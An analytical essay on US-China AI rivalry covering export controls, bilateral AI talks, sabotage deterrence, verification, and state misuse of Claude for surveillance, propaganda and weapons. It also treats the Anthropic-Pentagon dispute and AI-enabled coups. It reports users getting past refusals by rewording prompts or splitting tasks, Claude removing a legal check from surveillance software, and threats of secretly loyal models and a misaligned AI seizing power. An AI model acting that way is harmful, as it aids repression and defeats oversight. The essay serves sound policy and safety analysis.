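Critics worry that the controls also push China to become self-sufficient. Bessent said China had ordered few H200 chips as it tried to build its own chip industry, which he thought was "probably many years behind". He had reason to present the policy as a success, but his account suggests that some Chinese buyers are already doing without American chips they could get. If China's chipmakers catch up, the United States will lose both its lead and its means of influencing how fast China advances.

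China can also retaliate. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures. American industry needs gallium, germanium and antimony. China had suspended a ban on exporting these minerals to the United States, but the suspension was due to expire later in November.

Whether the controls are worth these drawbacks depends on how the United States uses the extra months they provide. If it uses them to test its models and repair software, the controls contribute to safety. If American companies carry on at full speed, both countries still reach dangerous capabilities, but China does so somewhat later and with more reason to resent the United States.

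### What the two governments have agreed

Trump and Xi agreed on AI talks when they met at the White House in September 2026. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the first of these talks was due by November. The two governments published almost the same commitments, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. Both governments will exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. The American text uses "super intelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI in general, while the text from China's State Council uses "AI".

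On 10 November, Bessent said the two countries also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him saying the talks should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". Exchanging testing methods looks more useful for safety than sharing information about capabilities, which in Armstrong's model could make a close race more dangerous. But the two are hard to separate, because a good test of whether a model can build a cyberattack also measures how capable it is.

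The incident channel could help now that a skilled cyberattack no longer suggests that a state was responsible, and may come from an AI agent that its developer failed to contain. If an American company's agents accidentally broke into a Chinese hospital, a quick warning from Washington might prevent retaliation. But Washington could send the same message if it had ordered the attack. China would be more likely to believe the warning if Washington had honestly reported smaller incidents in the past.

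In Shenzhen, Xi called on both countries to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The article also reports that China's foreign and commerce ministries opposed the new chip rules, and it quotes He Weiwen of the Center for China and Globalization, who wants the United States to take "concrete steps" to address the friction it has introduced. Global Times follows the official line, so the article is a good guide to Beijing's public message but not to how worried Chinese leaders are about AI in private.

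The next day, Bessent said Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. But he spoke both of "any military decisions" and of "major" military actions and operations, and the narrower wording could leave out most of what an army does. Xi's remarks about human control, as Global Times reports them, don't mention the military. In 2024 Xi and President Biden had already agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. The new commitment is an advance on that if both governments understand it as Bessent does.

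The meeting did not settle the dispute over chips. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the leaders expected to meet again in Miami in December. On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump said that the United States opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). Talks about testing and accidents can still continue, but an agreement to slow down together seems a long way off.

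### Threatening sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) offer an alternative to both racing and agreeing to slow down in *Superintelligence Strategy*. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplied data to AI developers. They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's attempt to build an AI that could dominate it, perhaps with cyberattacks and, if those failed, by bombing data centres.

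If every government expects this, none has much to gain from a bid for dominance. Hendrycks and his co-authors call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. Under MAIM, a state threatens to stop a rival's project before it succeeds, whereas the nuclear threat is to retaliate after an attack. To keep the arrangement stable, they suggest that rivals discuss which projects are threatening, watch each other's progress, and build large data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people.

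Their argument is awkward for people who want to race, because a lead big enough to let one country coerce others may also be big enough to provoke an attack. In Armstrong's model, a longer lead is always at least as safe as a shorter one, but the laggard in that model can only compete or lose, not attack.

The most developed criticism of deterrence is that governments can't see enough of their rivals' progress. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points out that spies can count chips and data centres but may miss a better algorithm. DeepSeek's release of its R1 model in January 2025 surprised senior American officials, even though the United States had been following China's AI for years. A breakthrough might also come too quickly for anyone to respond, or in one of a dozen laboratories that nobody was watching closely. And a spy close enough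 to judge a rival's progress can also steal its secrets.

This could easily go wrong. Suppose there are 20 large AI projects in the world and one is a bid for dominance. Spies recognise that project 90 per cent of the time and mistake each of the others for a bid for dominance 10 per cent of the time. On average they raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones, so a government that acted on every alarm would hit a harmless project about two times in three. If it waited for better evidence, it might act too late.

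Other critics doubt that threatening sabotage would work. Wildeford argues in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that AI lacks what made nuclear deterrence effective. Everybody can recognise a nuclear attack, but nobody has agreed what kind of AI project would justify sabotage, and the victim may not know who carried it out. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also questions whether sabotage could deny a country the technology. MIRI is promoting an alternative, in which governments halt the development of superintelligence, but it credits the proposal with raising the right problem.

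*Against racing to AGI* (2025), a paper that argues for cooperation over racing, concludes that sabotage would probably slow AI down but not stop it for good. It also identifies a conflict between sabotage and better security, since cyber sabotage stops working if companies can keep out foreign hackers, and bombing is then the only threat left. But developers need that security to stop criminals and hostile states from stealing models.

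Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, respond that capable nations would probably threaten sabotage anyway, and that the right measures could turn this impulse into something more stable. This is a fair reply to critics who imply that the proposal created the danger. But it doesn't solve the problem of false alarms, and deterrence needs much the same measures as an agreement to slow down, such as clear limits and reliable ways to observe a rival.

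### Checking that a rival has slowed

An agreement depends on each side's ability to detect cheating. In 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, where tests were much harder to detect from a distance. A column in The New Indian Express compares this ban with Amodei's proposed "speed limit" on AI that improves itself. Amodei models the limit on SALT, the American and Soviet arms talks that led to caps on missiles. Satellites can count missile silos, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks much the same from outside as one where an AI is answering users' questions.

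The Soviet Union's secret biological weapons programme is also a discouraging precedent, though the treaty it broke had no inspections. A small AI project would be easier to hide, since its most important products are files.

But governments can learn more through inspections than by watching from outside. Later arms treaties let each side's inspectors visit the other's bases, and Amodei's evaluators would do something similar inside AI companies. The largest training runs need tens of thousands of chips and a lot of electricity, which are hard to hide. An agreement could limit those runs first and leave smaller projects alone. Some cheating would go undetected, and the limits would have to be revised regularly because better algorithms would gradually let developers do more with fewer chips.

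How much cheating a country can tolerate depends on how much it thinks a small lead is worth. If a secret project could gain a rival two months, and a lead that short hardly matters, imperfect inspection is good enough. If, as Trump says, whoever wins AI wins, even one hidden data centre would be intolerable. Bessent has said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". Officials who believe this will find almost any agreement too risky, including one that would make both countries safer.

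The 2026 commitments avoid the problem by requiring very little. Each government can exchange testing methods or report an accident without letting anyone into its laboratories. The promise about military decisions is harder to check, because an outsider can't tell whether the officer who approved a strike considered it carefully or approves whatever the machine recommends. A joint exercise with published procedures might show how each side involves people in such decisions, but the officers might act differently because they would know the other side was watching.

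## Governments as misusers: surveillance, weapons and seizures of power

Governments can misuse AI against their own citizens, and even an elected government could do so. The case for staying ahead of China focuses instead on a rival government as the bad actor. In several cases in Anthropic's September 2026 report, officials or their apparent contractors used Claude to watch dissidents, spread propaganda and develop weapons. There is much better evidence of what these users built than of how it was used.

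### Watching citizens and exiles

One Claude subscriber, probably a consultant in Mali's capital, had Claude do most of the engineering for Lakana 360, a surveillance platform for Mali's state intelligence service. The platform covers about 25 million SIM cards on all three of the country's mobile networks and can write a dossier on any phone number. Malian law requires a court order for access to some of these records, but the subscriber had Claude remove that check from the dossier software. Anthropic reports that the platform is in place but does not say whom the service has investigated with it. Human Rights Watch and the US State Department have documented Malian security services detaining and abducting journalists and opposition figures. The platform runs on its own local AI models, so banning the subscriber did not shut it down.

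In China, people linked to local police and state security used Claude for "stability maintenance", the party-state's term for suppressing unrest. One user asked for a weekly stability maintenance report, and Claude refused. The user tried again with different prompts and got guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as close monitoring and coercive questioning. A local security bureau had Claude write daily briefings on dissidents abroad and asked it for the route of a pro-democracy march in Vancouver. Anthropic does not report what happened to the ten citizens or the marchers.

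Another Chinese user, perhaps a contractor for state security, tried to recruit informants in Syria who could report on Uyghur units in the new Syrian army. The user looked for people who were short of money or still had family in Xinjiang whom the Chinese authorities could pressure. The user spoke no Arabic, so Claude wrote the messages in Syrian dialect and translated the replies during live conversations, though it refused to help with covert interrogation. Anthropic does not report that anyone agreed to inform.

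Two Iranian units built tools to watch Iranians, including a browser add-on that posed as a prayer-times utility and collected people's social media identities. At least one member of the units used it. Jacob Klein of Anthropic told Axios that AI makes state surveillance cheaper without changing whom governments target, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. Even if their priorities stay the same, governments can then afford to watch people who were previously too unimportant.

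### A radio station in the Central African Republic

A Russian-speaking user in Bangui ran the daily output of a local radio station with Claude's help, in coordination with Russian state media. Claude turned pro-Russian talking points into scripts that sounded like the work of local journalists. It also wrote staff contracts that required loyalty to Russia and to the president of the Central African Republic, and recommended which employees to fire. Claude refused when the user wanted to name real people as militants so that the security forces would act against them. The user attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead.

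The station broadcast this material on FM radio every day. An outside group that investigates Russian influence tipped off Anthropic and confirmed who was involved, so the evidence does not come from the company alone. Most of the influence operations in Anthropic's report reached few real people, and the exceptions were mainly those distributed by state media. AI can write propaganda cheaply, but a government that owns a radio station can reach far more people with it than someone with many fake accounts.

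### Weapons on paper and in tests

Anthropic describes four cases of weapons development. In all of them the users already had relevant expertise, and Claude mostly supplied software and paperwork.

| Project | What users produced with Claude | Evidence of use |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-torpedo system for China's navy | A specification, a proposal of over 200 pages and parts of the software | None reported |
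| Software for suppressing air defences, China | A planning suite that went through 12 versions | Simulations, later with 12 targets in Taiwan |
| Attack drone swarm, Russia | Software meant to let drones choose and attack targets, including people, without human approval | Simulations and tests on real hardware |
| Guided rocket, Yemen | Guidance software | One test firing, which seems to have failed |

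The anti-torpedo user claimed to work for an American defence supplier. Anthropic thinks the user was associated with a Chinese manufacturer but cannot say which one. Claude repeatedly played a hostile reviewer so that the user could improve the proposal before real officials read it. This probably saved the user a lot of time, but there is no evidence that the navy accepted the proposal or that anyone built the weapon.

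The Yemeni group got much closer to a working weapon. It had also built simulation tools that work without Claude, so the ban may have slowed the group but not stopped it.

### Who counts as a bad actor

All of these users broke Anthropic's rules, but some may not have intended serious harm. American and European engineers design torpedo defences too. Such defences protect a ship's crew, although they might also protect a fleet invading Taiwan. Most governments intercept some phone calls, and most police forces watch people they consider dangerous.

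It seems better to judge government surveillance by what happens to its targets than by whether it is legal. The law does count against the Malian platform, which skips a check that Malian law requires. But the Chinese police may well have acted within Chinese law, and a government that controls its legislature can legalise almost any surveillance. Sending the police after people because they might complain about officials is a serious harm whether or not it is legal.

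This standard is less useful for weapons, because people judge a weapon largely by which side they support. Even some surveillance cases are unclear. Beijing calls the Uyghur units terrorists, while the Syrian government has taken them into its army. Most countries spy on groups they regard as terrorists, but fewer seek informants whose families they can threaten.

Anthropic's practice depends partly on who the user is. It bars Chinese military engineers from using Claude, but it supplied the US military with a version whose terms allowed offensive cyber operations. This fits Dario Amodei's view that democracies should have the stronger technology, but a Chinese official would not accept it as a neutral definition of misuse.

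Most of the governments in Anthropic's cases are ones the US government regards as hostile. The United Arab Emirates, a US partner, is an exception. Anthropic links Emirati officials to a covert campaign that included ghost-written testimony for the UN Human Rights Council. The US military is not among the cases, but this is little evidence of how it uses Claude, because Anthropic cannot see what the military asks Claude to do.

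### The dispute over military use of Claude

That last fact comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), which also sets out the undisputed facts of a conflict between Anthropic and the US Department of Defense (which the Trump administration calls the Department of War). In the autumn of 2025, the department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions on military use and allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of these restrictions but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans.

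Amodei argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI makes possible when they wrote surveillance law. The bans on these two uses existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them. The surveillance ban also protected only Americans.

On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to provide Claude without the limits. He said that if it refused, he would declare the company a supply chain risk or perhaps use emergency powers to make it comply. Anthropic refused. On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial dealings with it.

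Hegseth accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". There is a serious argument behind this accusation, since voters can remove a president but not a company's chief executive, and an officer needs to know in advance whether a tool will work. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump's agenda, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates operational uncertainty.

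The department also claimed that Anthropic might sabotage Claude during a war, but this claim did badly in court. The government dropped its suggestion that the company had a back door into models it had already delivered. A day after Hegseth signed the formal designation, his under secretary Emil Michael emailed Amodei about their draft contract, writing "I think we are very close here," which makes it hard to believe that Michael saw Anthropic as a saboteur.

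Hegseth had used two laws, and the courts have split over them. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the California court struck down one designation. She ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, and that the law behind the designation concerned sabotage by an adversary. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains that the second law covers risks from "any person". The majority thought that Claude's training could limit military operations even if Anthropic made no further changes to the model. They also thought that Anthropic's refusal of a contract term, not its public advocacy, had prompted the order.

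The dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, thought the second law also required malicious intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). Neither court found that Anthropic had any. The disagreement is about whether a supplier that openly limits what its product may do is a security risk. On the majority's reading, almost any AI company with principles could be one. In its request for a rehearing, Anthropic argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026).

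The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later Michael said the Pentagon was not using Claude for "war activities". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) also quotes him complaining that Anthropic's terms forbid weapons development and battlefield management. Those restrictions are much broader than the two bans in the court record, so he was either describing different terms or exaggerating.

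### How AI could make a coup easier

In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a small group, or even one person, seize power in a country. They note that even a dictator depends on soldiers to use force and on civil servants to carry out decisions, and these people can refuse, stall or warn others. If AI systems could do their work, a plotter would need far fewer accomplices.

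AI could make a coup more likely to succeed by reducing the number of officers it needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a coup needs 50 officers and each has a 90 per cent chance of going along with it. If they decide independently, the chance that all 50 do is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5 per cent. If AI cuts the number of officers to five, the chance is about 59 per cent. The real odds would differ, because officers watch one another rather than deciding independently and a coup can survive a few refusals, but a plan that needs fewer people still has fewer ways to fail.

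Davidson and his co-authors identify three ways AI could increase the risk of a seizure of power. Leaders could replace staff with AI systems that are loyal to them personally rather than to the law. Someone could train a system to secretly serve a particular person or group, and an army or ministry could adopt it without knowing. Or a few people could keep the strongest systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and hack better than anyone who might stop them.

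*AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of the paper it published, names heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects as the most likely culprits. A company's leaders have no army, but they get the strongest models first and control how those models are trained, so they could be in the best position to plant a secret loyalty. This applies to Anthropic and OpenAI as much as to any Chinese company, and their warnings about foreign misuse give little reassurance on this point.

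Tom Davidson describes three ways a tiny group could use AI to seize power (Wiblin, 2025). Plotters could subvert an existing army, a private group could build its own AI-controlled force, or an elected leader could use AI to dismantle checks and balances. The third probably requires the least new technology, since a leader who already commands the police mainly needs to find opponents and replace reluctant officials.

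The surveillance cases offer a little evidence for the argument. One consultant did the engineering for a national surveillance system, and a Chinese intelligence unit that once had many teams of analysts now works from a single office with an AI assistant. In both cases, fewer people are left who might leak or object. However, officials in these countries did similar work long before they had AI, so their reluctance can't have been much of an obstacle.

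One objection to the whole argument is that soldiers and officials have often helped people seize power, so replacing them with machines may remove less protection than Davidson and his co-authors fear. Still, coups have also failed because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd, which could not happen with machines that always obey.

Another objection is that the argument assumes AI much stronger than today's. Davidson and his co-authors describe systems that surpass the best human experts at weapons development, strategy and hacking. An army would also have to give such systems control of enough force to defeat everyone else. Many generals would resist this, if only to protect their own positions, though fear of a faster enemy might persuade them. And if courts, legislatures and rival agencies have equally good AI, they can use it to uncover a plot, which is why exclusive access matters so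 much to the argument.

Anyone plotting a coup with AI would also have to trust the AI. In a LessWrong discussion of *AI-enabled coups*, one commenter argues that a human coup would make it very easy for a misaligned AI to take power for itself, because the plotter couldn't easily use people to control it. This risk might deter a careful plotter, but it increases the danger to everyone else, because a reckless plotter could go ahead and lose control of the country to the AI.

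### The trouble with obedience

If AI reliably did what its operator wanted, someone plotting to seize power would no longer have to worry about whether accomplices could be trusted. The same LessWrong commenter notes that if someone told AI systems to take over a country and they handed that person power, alignment would seem to be working. Much of the work to keep AI safe from its own errors also makes it more useful to a tyrant.

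Developers should still make AI reliable, because an unreliable system that might disrupt a coup might also disrupt a hospital or start a war. They could train AI to obey within limits, much as many armies expect soldiers to follow orders but refuse plainly criminal ones.

It is hard to decide who should set the limits. An AI that refuses whatever it judges to be wrong is hard to correct when its judgement is bad, and it gives great influence to whoever trained that judgement. The appeals court took seriously the department's fear that people might die if Claude refused to cooperate during a military operation. An AI that refused only a short list of requests, such as helping to cancel an election or to detain people in defiance of a court, would interfere much less with ordinary military work. But a coup rarely starts with such a plain order. The plotters usually claim to be restoring the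 constitution, and the AI may have no way to check whether that is true.

### Refusal, law and divided control

Refusal by the model can work even in countries without independent courts, but its record so far is mixed. In one Iranian case, Claude refused nine in ten openly malicious requests, but its safeguards did worse when the user split the work into harmless-looking pieces. Refusal also does not protect against people who control the model's training or run their own copy, including some of those most likely to carry out a coup.

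Legal limits can bind those people, as long as they obey the law. Allowing "all lawful uses" protects citizens only as well as the law does, and the officials who want to use the AI are usually the first to interpret the law. Courts may also be too slow to stop an attempt to seize power, which could be over in a day. Anthropic waited almost six months for Judge Lin's final ruling.

A ban passed by Congress would still have a big advantage over a contract like Anthropic's, because it would apply to every supplier. Hegseth told Anthropic that the department had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns, so the company's refusal could change who supplied the AI without changing what the military did with it. Voters could also hold someone responsible for a ban.

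Divided control is meant to stop any one person or company from misusing the strongest systems alone. Davidson and his co-authors recommend auditing models for secret loyalties, sharing access among several parties, and buying AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. Whether using several suppliers reduces the risk depends on how many of their systems an attack needs. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of three suppliers has a one in ten chance of having planted a secret loyalty. If an attack needs the approval of all three systems, the chance that all three are compromised is 1 in 1,000. If any one system is enough to launch the attack, the chance that at least one is compromised is 27 per cent, compared with 10 per cent for a single supplier.

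Using several suppliers makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses its requests. Sharing the strongest models increases the risk of theft. Giving a legislature's auditors access would be much less risky than releasing the models to the public, though auditors can be careless or corrupt.

Control over the US military's Claude models was already divided in a limited way. Anthropic trained each model, and the defence department and its cloud providers tested it before approving it for use. But a defence department mainly wants to know whether a model will do what its officers ask. Testers who don't answer to the people giving the orders should check whether the model would also obey an illegal one.
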